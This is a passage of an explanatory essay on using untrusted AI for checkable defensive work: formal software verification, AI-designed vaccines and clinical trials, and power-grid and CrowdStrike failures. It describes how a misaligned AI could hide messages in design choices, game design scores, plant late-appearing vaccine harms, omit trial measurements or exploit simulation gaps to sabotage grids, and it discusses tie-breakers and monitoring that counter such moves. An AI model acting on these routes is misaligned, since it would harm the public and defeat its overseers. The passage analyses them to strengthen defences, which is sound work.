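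That is a speed-up of about four or five times, though it comes from one project and depends on a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken. At the same rate, seL4 would have taken two or three person-years instead of 11. This would make verification practical for many small, critical programs, but not for an operating system such as Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. More capable AI could change this quickly, although people would still have to decide what the code is supposed to do.

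### Buterin's case for verifying a small core

Buterin argued in May 2026 that AI systems that find software flaws are a serious but temporary danger. He expects defenders to be better off than before once they have adjusted, partly because AI will make formal verification much less work. He disagrees with those who think security will depend mainly on outspending the attacker on computing.

He thinks verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. His main example is the STARK, a cryptographic method for proving to others that a program ran correctly, without their having to rerun it. STARK software is very complicated, but its central requirement is fairly short: if the software accepts a claim that program P turns input x into output y, then either P does that or somebody has broken the underlying cryptography. For other software, an AI could write one version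 for speed and another for human readers, and prove that the two always behave the same way. People would then need to read only the second version.

Buterin acknowledges the method's weaknesses. In the failures he collected, developers had either left part of the system unproved or forgotten to state an important property. Libcrux, a cryptography library with verified parts, produced different keys from the same input on different machines because a section written for certain processors had no completed proof. He adds that ten versions of Ethereum's virtual machine could be provably equivalent and still share a fatal flaw.

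No proof can show that a program does everything people want, because nobody can write all of that down. Buterin sees tests, type systems (rules about what kinds of data a program may combine) and proofs as different ways of stating the same intention and checking that the statements agree. The more varied the statements, the less likely they are to all omit the same thing. This is a good reason to have several people write specifications separately. Having one AI write them all gives much less protection, as does having copies of one model review each other's patches.

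He proposes verifying only a small "secure core", which includes parts of the operating system. The core controls the rest of the software and confines it in sandboxes with few permissions. If a sandboxed program fails, the core still protects the user's data and money. An untrusted AI could then write most software without proofs, as long as the core was sound and the permissions were suitable. Choosing those permissions is another specification problem, and a program that needs access to everybody's medical records could still misuse those records.

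For now, this is more a forecast than a track record. One of Buterin's main examples is Hirai's evm-asm, an attempt to write Ethereum's virtual machine in low-level code with proofs. Its project page, Reservoir's *evm.asm*, describes it as an experimental prototype and warns against using it for anything of value. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Hirai describes approving AI-written proofs on his phone and producing 200 to 600 changes a day. That pace is reasonable if the changes affect only proofs, but nobody could review specifications that fast.

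### Extending proofs to the physical world

Some researchers hope to apply the same method to masks, factories and power grids. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions or products affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the effects will stay within those limits.

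Dalrymple pursued one version of this as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use in a suitable container. The AI works in a sealed computer system and sends out only a design or a piece of software, with a proof that it meets its specification.

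Dalrymple gives the example of a protective mask. People specify its cost, weight and efficiency, but many designs could meet these requirements, and a hostile AI could hide a message in its choice among them. If 1,024 designs are acceptable, the choice can carry ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A design with a thousand independent details, each with 1,024 acceptable options, could carry 10,000 bits, enough for a short program. Dalrymple would therefore add perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one answer is best. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the best one, so it could choose only whether to answer. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5% to 12% of GDP.

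The world model in this scheme is a set of explicit scientific assumptions and is not meant to predict everything that will happen. For example, it might support a proof that the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1% without forecasting the weather on any particular day. Neural networks could still help by proposing solutions to difficult equations, because the verifier can substitute each solution into its equation and measure the error.

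The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, doubted that this would remove the uncertainty. If he does not know whether the world model is right, he has only moved his doubt from the AI's action to the model. He also could not see how a collection of narrow guarantees would protect society. Andrew Dickson made a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs about the physical world can be no better than the models and measurements behind them, and that these are far too crude for threats such as engineered pathogens.

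Dalrymple replied to Labenz that the science relevant to infrastructure is already well established and fairly simple to state, though he thought auditing it all might take hundreds of thousands of scientists. For biological threats, he would verify that an automated factory can make only masks, rather than try to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. This is a sensible response to Dickson's objection, since a factory is much easier to model than the human body. But it works by choosing defences that are simple to specify, so it doesn't help with tasks such as recognising a new pathogen.

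### Why Dalrymple changed his emphasis

Dalrymple left the programme in 2026, and it continues under Nora Ammann. He still thinks the engineering is feasible. When he proposed an early version in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years, and he says the work is on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027. But so far the work has mostly produced theory, and he now thinks it will arrive too late to prevent dangerous systems from existing.

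His original plan also required governments to make every developer with enough computing power use AI in this contained way. He gave up on that after Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had a major project to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, which it cannot buy from the Dutch company ASML. He thinks China's leaders have little reason to agree to a general slowdown if they believe they can catch up.

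Dalrymple has also become much more optimistic about alignment. He has questioned successive language models to see whether they show moral wisdom, and he thinks that some began to do so in 2025. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%. As he admits, this is weak evidence for anyone else, because it rests largely on his own impressions. A model that had only learned to sound wise might give the same impression.

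Dalrymple still values verified software because he expects both rogue and aligned AIs to exist. He hopes the aligned ones will form a coalition against the rogue ones, using proofs to show each other that their software is reliable. The original containment scheme was meant to get useful work out of an AI whatever its goals, but the coalition depends on many of its members already being aligned.

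## Designing vaccines and antibodies

The human body is much harder to model than a mask factory, so nobody can prove mathematically that a vaccine is safe and effective. Developers have to test it in people. This takes far longer than testing a software patch, but the designer's motives have just as little effect on the result. If an AI designs a vaccine that doesn't work, vaccinated people will catch the disease about as often as everyone else, whatever the AI claimed.

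A vaccine presents the immune system with an antigen, usually a harmless piece of a germ, so that the body can recognise the real germ later. An antibody is a protein that sticks to one particular target and can stop it from working. The body makes antibodies after vaccination, but doctors can also inject ready-made ones. A new design of either kind normally goes through seven stages:

1. Computed design. A program proposes molecules and scores how well each should stick to its target.
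2. Laboratory tests. Researchers make the best-scoring molecules and measure whether they really bind, and then whether they do anything useful to cells or viruses in a dish.
3. Animal studies. These look for poisonous effects and, where a suitable animal exists, for protection against the disease.
4. Phase 1. A few dozen volunteers, usually healthy ones for a vaccine, receive increasing doses. The main question is whether the product causes common side effects that appear quickly.
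5. Phase 2. Hundreds of people receive it, which helps developers choose a dose and see how the response varies.
6. Phase 3. Thousands or tens of thousands of people take part, and investigators compare those who received the product with those who did not.
7. Monitoring after approval. Doctors and health agencies look for harms too rare or too slow to appear in the trials.

The early human trials are limited. *A phase 1, single-center, randomized, dose finding study* tested a COVID-19 vaccine and tracked local reactions for seven days, other adverse events for a month and serious ones for six months. Measuring the immune response was a secondary aim, and the trial was not meant to show whether the vaccine prevented disease.

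### From a computed design to one that binds

Computers can propose far more molecules than a laboratory can test. In *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025), a model generated 10,000 versions of one antibody loop. The researchers kept the 500 that the model produced most often, sorted them into 190 groups of similar designs, and made one design from each group.

The scores that programs use to choose among designs are not very reliable. *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026) reports that the same 21,784 designs had a computed hit rate of 33% on one measure and 19% on a closely related one. An AI that keeps adjusting its designs to raise such a score may succeed without making them bind any better. Laboratory results are much harder to inflate in this way. The same project tested four of its leading molecules individually,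 and all four bound tightly.

*ProteoCraft* (2026) reports some of the best recent laboratory results. Of 35 computer-designed miniproteins (very small artificial proteins), 29 (83%) bound to their target. Four of nine single-domain antibodies (44%) bound to a different target. The researchers tested only the nine antibodies they could produce in sufficient quantity, so the success rate among all the antibody designs may be lower. They still have to test whether these molecules also bind to anything else and whether they have a useful effect.

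A molecule can also pass a binding test by sticking to the testing material rather than to the target. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, which are short strands of genetic material that fold up and attach to a target. In the first round, 20 of 196 designs (10.2%) appeared to bind to myoglobin, a muscle protein. For the second round, the researchers added a counter-screen, a test that removes molecules that stick to the testing material, and the hit rate fell to 9 of 244 (3.7%). In the third round, after the agents had learned from these results, it rose to 184 of 549 (33.5%).

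The counter-screen was necessary even though nobody suspected the agents of cheating. Stickiness is a familiar problem, so the researchers knew to check for it. Harms that nobody has thought of are harder to screen out, which is one reason developers go on to test in animals and people.

### The first AI designs in human trials

pEVAC-PS may be the furthest along of the AI-designed vaccines for epidemic diseases. According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new universal vaccine technology* (2026), it was the first vaccine tested in humans whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. Researchers at Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax used machine learning to find features shared by the group of coronaviruses behind SARS and COVID-19. They combined these features into a single antigen, which they hope will also protect against members of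 the group that have not yet infected people.

Clubic's *Sans aiguille et créé par l'IA* reports that the Phase 1 trial ran from December 2021 to September 2023, with 39 healthy volunteers. There were no serious adverse events, but the immune response was weak. Levels of antibodies that bind to the viruses stayed close to their starting point at every dose, and larger doses did no better. Pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* quotes the researchers' acknowledgement that the vaccine had not shown "broad or robust neutralising activity", meaning there was little sign that the antibodies could stop a range of these viruses from infecting cells.

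It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the vaccine itself. All the volunteers had already received two or three doses of other COVID-19 vaccines, according to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, and waves of infection passed through Britain during the trial. The trial's registry entry, the ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*, describes a non-randomised study in which everyone knew what they were receiving. That design is reasonable for finding a safe dose but poor for separating the vaccine's effect from other influences. The researchers now plan a larger Phase 2 trial. The antigen also dates from 2021 at the latest, so its performance is weak evidence of what current AI systems could design.

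Some AI-designed antibodies have reached human trials, though the evidence comes mainly from their makers. Biolojic Design (2026) says that imneskibart, the first such antibody to enter human trials, has reached Phase 2. BigHat Biosciences has given its AI-engineered antibody to a first patient in a Phase 1 trial for stomach and related cancers. Work on epidemic diseases seems to be at an earlier stage. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a company that has raised $36 million and is designing antibodies against bird flu and future viruses.

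### How a trial measures protection

Phase 3 is where investigators find out whether a vaccine prevents disease. They compare attack rates, meaning the share of people in each group who fall ill:

efficacy = 1 − (attack rate with the vaccine ÷ attack rate without it)

If the vaccine does nothing, the two rates are about equal and efficacy is about zero. If nobody who received the vaccine falls ill, efficacy is 100%.

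In Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine trial, for example, investigators at 152 sites randomly assigned 43,548 volunteers to receive the vaccine or a placebo injection, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. The two groups should therefore have been alike in everything else. The people assessing the volunteers did not know who had received the vaccine, so they could not look harder for illness in one group. The main count covered illness that began at least seven days after the second dose.

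*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives the numbers: 8 cases among 17,411 people in the vaccine group and 162 among 17,511 in the control group. The efficacy is therefore:

- Attack rate with the vaccine: 8 ÷ 17,411 = 0.046%
- Attack rate without it: 162 ÷ 17,511 = 0.925%
- Efficacy: 1 − (0.046 ÷ 0.925) = 0.95, or 95%

The vaccine group had only eight cases, so chance could have shifted this figure somewhat. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports a 95% confidence interval of 90.3% to 97.6%.

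A randomized vaccine trial is a very good check on an untrusted designer. To fake the result, someone would have to interfere with the random assignment, the diagnoses or the counting, and an AI that only designs the vaccine can't access any of them.

However, the investigators counted only COVID-19 with symptoms and a positive test, so the 95% does not show how often vaccinated people caught the virus without symptoms or whether they could pass it on. There was also much less evidence on severe disease. The review *COVID‐19* reports one severe case in the vaccine group and nine in the placebo group. With groups of equal size, that is an efficacy of 89%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%.

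The trial also could not reveal much about harms that develop slowly. The investigators had followed safety for a median of two months when the first results appeared, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. Once regulators authorised the vaccine, it was hard to justify withholding it from the placebo group. Vaccinating those volunteers would make a long-term blinded comparison impossible, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*.

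### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose investigators see no case of a particular harm among n vaccinated people. If the harm's true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So the investigators can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

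None of the 39 people who received pEVAC-PS had a serious adverse event, but the true rate could still have been as high as 3/n, or 1 in 13. The vaccine group of the Pfizer trial had about 21,700 people, so a harm that never occurred there could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 7,200. At that rate, it would affect about 14,000 of every 100 million people vaccinated. To exclude a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, investigators need 30,000 vaccinated people and no cases, which requires 60,000 volunteers if half receive a placebo.

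Most harms also occur in people who never had the vaccine, so investigators have to show that these harms are more common among vaccinated people. That usually requires studying even more people.

RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, shows how this can go wrong. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and the vaccine prevented 70–90% of severe cases in trials. American regulators approved it on 31 August 1998. A few vaccinated infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the trials were not designed to measure this risk, and the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated infants was not statistically significant. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and officials arranged to look for cases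 in the national reporting system.

By 7 July 1999 there were 15 reports, and health authorities suspended vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on 15 October. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* counts 101 confirmed cases by then. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives the usual estimate of the risk, about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, while *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a somewhat higher range of 1 in 9,474 to 1 in 4,670.

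These extra cases could easily have gone unnoticed, because about two to six in every 10,000 American infants would develop intussusception in their first year anyway. Their timing revealed the link to RotaShield. The risk was more than 30 times the normal level three to seven days after the first dose, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*. In any two weeks, 10,000 unvaccinated infants would have at most about 0.2 cases, so one extra case stands out. The same number of extra cases spread over several years would have been far harder to connect with the vaccine.

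The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* notes that both trials were large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and that neither found one. But *Childhood Intussusception* reports that after approval, monitoring in some countries found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. In a trial with 30,000 vaccinated infants, that risk would produce less than one extra case on average. Investigators would need at least ten times as many infants to rule it out.

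Larger trials also delay vaccines. Successors to RotaShield took eight more years of research to reach the market. Before vaccination, rotavirus killed an estimated 352,000 to 592,000 people a year, most in poor countries. In a country where many infants die of rotavirus, a vaccine with RotaShield's risk could still save far more lives than it took. A trial can estimate the lives saved and lost, but people have to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. They can also approve a vaccine and keep checking its safety as it is introduced. India did this with its own rotavirus vaccine, ROTAVAC, whose trials had been too small to assess intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* found no increase in three states.

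### What a 100-day vaccine would skip

In an epidemic, people may not have time for all seven stages. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine received its first authorisation 326 days after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. That was very fast for a vaccine, but by then COVID-19 had killed 1.6 million people. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants the next vaccine to be ready within 100 days of somebody recognising the threat.

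CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) estimates that developers could get down to 250–300 days by combining the best practices from COVID-19, if regulators still required a complete Phase 3 trial. The 100-day plan divides the time differently:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Adapt a prototype vaccine to the new germ | 5 weeks |
| Test it in a rapidly growing group of people | 8 weeks |
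| Obtain emergency approval for those at highest risk | 1 week |

The plan assumes that developers have already made and tested prototypes for related germs, so only small changes are needed, and that trial sites, factories and regulators are ready to start. Above all, it assumes that regulators would approve the vaccine because it produced an immune response, before they knew whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. Sarah Gilbert, who led the development of Oxford University's COVID-19 vaccine, said at CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit* that the goal leaves no time for Phase 3 trials like those of 2020.

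AI could help with the adaptation, but it cannot do much to speed up a Phase 3 trial. The Pfizer result depended on 170 people falling ill, which the investigators had to wait for. They could shorten the wait by recruiting more volunteers or choosing places where the disease was spreading quickly, but a better vaccine design would not make the unvaccinated group catch the disease sooner.

Approving a vaccine on its immune response reintroduces a specification gap that Phase 3 trials close, because regulators would be measuring something that usually goes with protection rather than protection itself. If the vaccine is a small variation on a well-studied one, earlier trials may show what level of antibodies is enough. Nobody would have that evidence for an entirely new AI design. An AI that had optimised its design for high antibody levels might also have found one that produces them without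 protecting people, much as a patching tool can find a patch that passes the tests without fixing the flaw.

Safety checks would be shorter too. If 3,000 people received the vaccine during the eight weeks and none had a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could still be 1 in 1,000, and harms that take three months to appear would be missed. CEPI acknowledges that the plan brings new risks and should go ahead only with the right safeguards. Its main response to those risks is to start with the people in most danger and keep collecting data as the vaccine reaches others.

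An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, tested some of this in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. There was no approved vaccine. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. One manufacturer made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in only 14 days. But 100 days after the declaration of an international emergency, there was still no approved vaccine. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September.

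Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, still consider the 100-day goal within reach. They emphasise manufacturing, trial sites, regulation and money, which suggests that vaccine design was not the main obstacle. They say CEPI was seeking another $128 million to avoid delays to the later trials. Carlsmith and Buterin both list other biological defences, some of which, such as protective equipment, can be ready before an outbreak without this kind of trial.

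A vaccine with an undetected 1 in 1,000 risk could be well worth taking for a nurse treating patients in that outbreak, because the disease was killing roughly half of the people known to have it. The same vaccine would be much harder to justify for a billion healthy people in places the virus might never reach. Vaccinating those at highest risk first therefore makes sense, and it also limits the damage if the vaccine turns out to be harmful.

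### Could a designer hide a harm?

A misaligned AI might design a vaccine that works as promised but also causes harm that trials miss, much as it might plant a flaw in code. Trials limit what it could hide. If a harm affected one person in ten within days, a trial with 39 volunteers would have about a 98% chance of including at least one case. A Phase 3 trial would easily expose a serious and unusual reaction that affected one person in a hundred, provided it occurred within the follow-up period. Investigators would therefore normally notice a harm common enough to cripple a society. They might miss one that affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, which would be terrible for those people but would not by itself give a rogue AI much power over everyone else.

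This argument fails for harms that are common but appear late, or that occur mainly in groups not included in the trial. Larger trials do not solve the first problem, since following a million volunteers for two months cannot detect harms that first appear in the third year. The 100-day plan gives up some of the protection against late harms that an ordinary timetable provides.

Designing such a harm deliberately would be very difficult. An AI would have to predict a molecule's effects in many different human bodies, over a long time, without experiments to check its predictions. Current systems often fail to predict whether a molecule will stick to a single protein in a dish. This is fairly reassuring about today's AI, but a defence against much more capable systems should not rely on biology remaining too hard for them.

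Sabotage is also harder in a vaccine than in software in one respect. A program can check the date or the computer's name and misbehave only after testing ends, whereas a vaccine's effects cannot depend on whether the recipient is in a trial, except through real differences such as age, health or elapsed time. A trial that includes the kinds of people who will later receive the vaccine is therefore a fair sample of its effects on them, for as long as investigators follow the participants.

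People could reduce the remaining risk by giving the AI less freedom. CEPI's prototypes are meant for speed, but they are also useful here, because an AI that may make only a few changes to a well-understood vaccine has fewer places to hide something, and experts can examine each change. Dalrymple's tie-breakers for masks rely on the same idea. Health agencies could also use several vaccines from independent designers, so that one bad design would not reach everybody. CEPI is already funding three Bundibugyo vaccines based on different technologies, in case some fail for ordinary reasons.

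Monitoring can stop a harmful vaccine from reaching more people, as it did with RotaShield, but doctors cannot take back the doses they have given. This makes vaccination less reversible than most software updates and strengthens the case for introducing a new design gradually, even after a successful Phase 3 trial.

All of these protections also require the AI to stay out of the testing. That may be hard, because outbreak trials involve a lot of paperwork that AI could do faster. In *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*, PATH, a global health organisation, describes how it and CEPI assessed AI for drafting trial protocols. A protocol sets out which harms investigators will look for, in whom and for how long. If the AI that designed a vaccine also drafted its trial protocol, it could leave out the one measurement that would expose a hidden harm, and a hurried reviewer would have to notice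 the omission.

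## Changing power grids and other running systems

A vaccine developer can give a new design to a few dozen volunteers and stop if they fall ill, but an engineer changing a national power grid has no such trial group, because there is only one grid and people need it all the time. Hardening infrastructure means changing its equipment, settings and software so that faults and attacks do less damage. An AI could design many of these changes, and people could test them on a copy, such as spare machines or a computer simulation. But a copy always leaves something out, and the effects of that omission appear only when the change reaches the real system.

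### A rule that people can check

Grid operators have at least one requirement precise enough to serve as a specification. The N-1 rule requires a grid to keep working after it loses any one component, such as a power line, transformer or generator. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, describes the rule as the standard basis for designing and operating power systems.

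Suppose three identical lines supply a city. They share the load equally, and each can carry up to 100 MW.

- At 180 MW in total, each line carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, so the grid passes.
- At 210 MW in total, each line carries 70 MW. If one fails, the other two have to carry 105 MW each, so the grid fails the rule.

At 210 MW every line is well below its limit, so the problem shows up only in the calculation. A program can repeat this calculation for every component in turn. Control rooms typically run such analyses automatically, for example every five or ten minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. If an AI proposed a new way to route power, operators could run the same check on their own computers without trusting the AI.

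However, the rule covers only one loss at a time. If one line fails while the total is 180 MW, losing another would put all 180 MW on the last line, so operators have to reduce the total to 100 MW before the grid satisfies the rule again. They may have little time to do this. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes an example in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A broken wire put a 400 kV line out of action, generation in one part of the grid unexpectedly fell a couple of minutes later, and overloads then grew.

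Checking every combination of failures quickly becomes impossible as the combinations get larger. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs, but about 2 × 10²⁷ possible sets of twelve, so somebody has to decide which combinations are worth checking.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. According to the official investigation's first findings, reported in Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), planners had found no breach of the N-1 rule beforehand. The cause was excessive voltage rather than overloaded lines.

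Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Spain's renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when they produced less electricity, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. If the voltage gets too high, a plant disconnects to protect its equipment. It then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more plants disconnect.

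ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary of findings by 49 investigators, and Power Magazine's account give the following sequence:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage oscillated in two episodes. Operators followed an agreed procedure, cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.
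2. From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed as large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW.
3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation.
4. Between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18 the grid lost another 727 MW near Badajoz and 928 MW across several provinces.
5. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected and the system had collapsed.

Only 27 seconds passed between the Granada failure and the collapse. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation runs short, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Red Eléctrica points out that cutting off customers raises the voltage, so this defence against a shortage of generation made the excess voltage worse.

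Red Eléctrica (2025) counted the day's failures up to "N-12" and argued in its public summary that events had far exceeded the N-1 rule. The company has an interest in making that argument, and the count makes the blackout sound more like bad luck than it was. Many of the failures had the same cause, and each made the next more likely. Three weeks later, high voltage also blacked out North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that operators there had run the grid above its 420 kV limit, and that every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks disconnected. A simulation that removes components one at a time does not show what happens when one condition disconnects many of them together.

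The planners were also wrong about the Spanish grid. Red Eléctrica had assumed in its daily calculations that every plant obeyed the rules, but investigators found that several large conventional generators had reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and neither the national operator nor local networks could monitor most rooftop solar panels. Spain also let its 400 kV grid reach 435 kV, the voltage above which some generators were allowed to disconnect. A plan could have passed every test on a model in which all plants behaved correctly and still have failed on the real grid.

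Even the official definition of a voltage violation excluded the overvoltage in Spain's blackout of 28 April 2025. According to the part of the investigators' report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the European incident scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. The scale is meant for classifying incidents afterwards rather than warning operators. Still, an AI trained to avoid voltage violations on this scale would not have been penalized for those 16 seconds.

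Some of the work of hardening a grid can still be checked. The investigators found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, and they recommended checking the voltage at which each plant disconnects. An untrusted AI could compare thousands of these settings with the rules, and an engineer could confirm each error it reported by inspecting the plant. It would be harder to tell whether the AI had failed to report any errors.

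### The CrowdStrike update

Sometimes the defensive change itself brings down the system. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack, and frequently sends it new detection rules, which take effect without any change to the program's code. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

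CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the company's software. In February 2024, the company had introduced a template for rules that detect misuse of certain channels that Windows programs use to communicate. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20.

An automatic validator checked each new rule against the definition. The July rules were valid for a template with 21 inputs, so they passed. The validator did not check how many inputs the program would supply.

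The mistake had gone unnoticed because both the tests and the earlier rules used a wildcard for input 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never had to read the missing input. One of the July rules required a particular value instead. When the program tried to read input 21, it went past the end of its list of inputs and crashed. Falcon runs partly in the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

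TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's first review of the incident, which gave three reasons for releasing the update: tests in March, trust in the validator and the success of earlier rules. None of these was evidence about input 21. Microsoft's certification tests didn't provide any either, because they covered each version of Falcon only with the rule files that existed at the time.

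Better checking could have prevented this crash. CrowdStrike has since made Falcon confirm that an input exists before reading it. A machine-checked proof that the program never reads past the end of the list of inputs would also have prevented the crash, but it would not have prevented rules from missing real attacks or blocking harmless programs.

### Staged rollout, rollback and simulation

CrowdStrike concluded that it should release such rules in stages. Under its new procedure, a rule goes to test machines and then to progressively larger groups of customers, while the company watches for crashes and other problems. A staged release would probably have kept the July incident small, because the faulty rule crashed a machine as soon as Windows reported the relevant kind of event.

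Rarer flaws can get through. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 machines to receive it will crash. A planted flaw could also stay inactive until the update has reached everyone. Longer stages catch more problems, but they leave the remaining customers unprotected for longer against the attack that the update is meant to detect. If the company waits a day after each of three stages, its last customers get the update three days late.

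Introducing a change to a grid in stages is also difficult, because some dangers depend on how many plants have made the change. One solar plant that absorbs reactive power in fixed proportion to its output does little harm, but Spain had enough such plants to move the voltage of the whole grid. A trial at a few plants might go perfectly without revealing this problem.

Rollback means restoring the previous version when a change goes wrong. It works well if the system is still running and there is time to use it. A computer that crashes whenever it starts may not be able to download the old version, and then somebody has to repair it by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were back within hours, but it was 29 July before about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

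The Spanish operators also had trouble reversing a change. Voltage had fallen at times during the oscillations, so they had disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. When the voltage rose, they needed the reactors back. At 12:32, only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to connect the rest manually, and the grid collapsed before they could finish. Restoring the old settings would not then have restored the power. Operators had to restart power stations and rebuild the network region by region, and several of their first attempts failed.

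Simulation avoids these risks, since a simulated blackout hurts nobody. It is probably the best check available for a large change to a grid, and the AI that proposed the change need not have any access to the computer that runs it. The difficulty is knowing whether the simulation resembles the grid. EPRI notes that operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions on the morning of the blackout, and that rapid switching can outpace the tools meant to analyse it. (Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, so it is not a neutral account of who was at fault.)

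People can improve a simulation by comparing it with measurements, but they can still disagree about what the measurements show. The official investigators considered the actions taken against the oscillations successful, while EPRI judged them relatively ineffective, partly because it calculated that the oscillations were still dying away very slowly. An AI could exploit such uncertainty to sabotage the grid. For example, if it knew that some plants broke the voltage rules but the model assumed they all obeyed, it could propose a change that was safe in the model but dangerous on the grid. This would be even easier if the same AI had built the model.

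### AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published guidance on using AI with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as generators, dams and water treatment plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because a model may make up information and operators may then act on it. The agencies were not writing about an AI that deliberately misleads its operators, though that would be a further reason for caution.

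Some AI is already close to the equipment. The guidance describes controllers that run small predictive models to spot unusual readings or balance loads, while language models mostly work in business systems, on data exported from the plant. CISA and the other agencies recommend several ways to limit what an AI can do:

- Test it on separate equipment first, where possible.
- Send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network.
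- Limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.
- Keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

These are sensible precautions, and they fit the claim that AI defenders need only do checkable work. If an AI predicts which generator will fail next month, engineers can investigate before they act. The agencies' fictional example is a system that gives 30 days' warning of a generator failure and reduces downtime by 25%. Its owners could measure the downtime, although a system that raised false alarms might meet that target by having them replace equipment too early.

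Human approval is much less useful when equipment has to respond in seconds. Nobody could have reviewed an AI's proposals one by one in the 27 seconds after the Granada failure. ENTSO-E's investigators recommended connecting reactors automatically because connecting them by hand had been too slow. An AI could help design a fixed rule in advance, such as "connect this reactor if the voltage stays above 420 kV for two seconds", and engineers could test the rule before a simple controller used it. The control room would not need a language model. The engineers would still have to check that many reactors connecting at once would not push the voltage too low.

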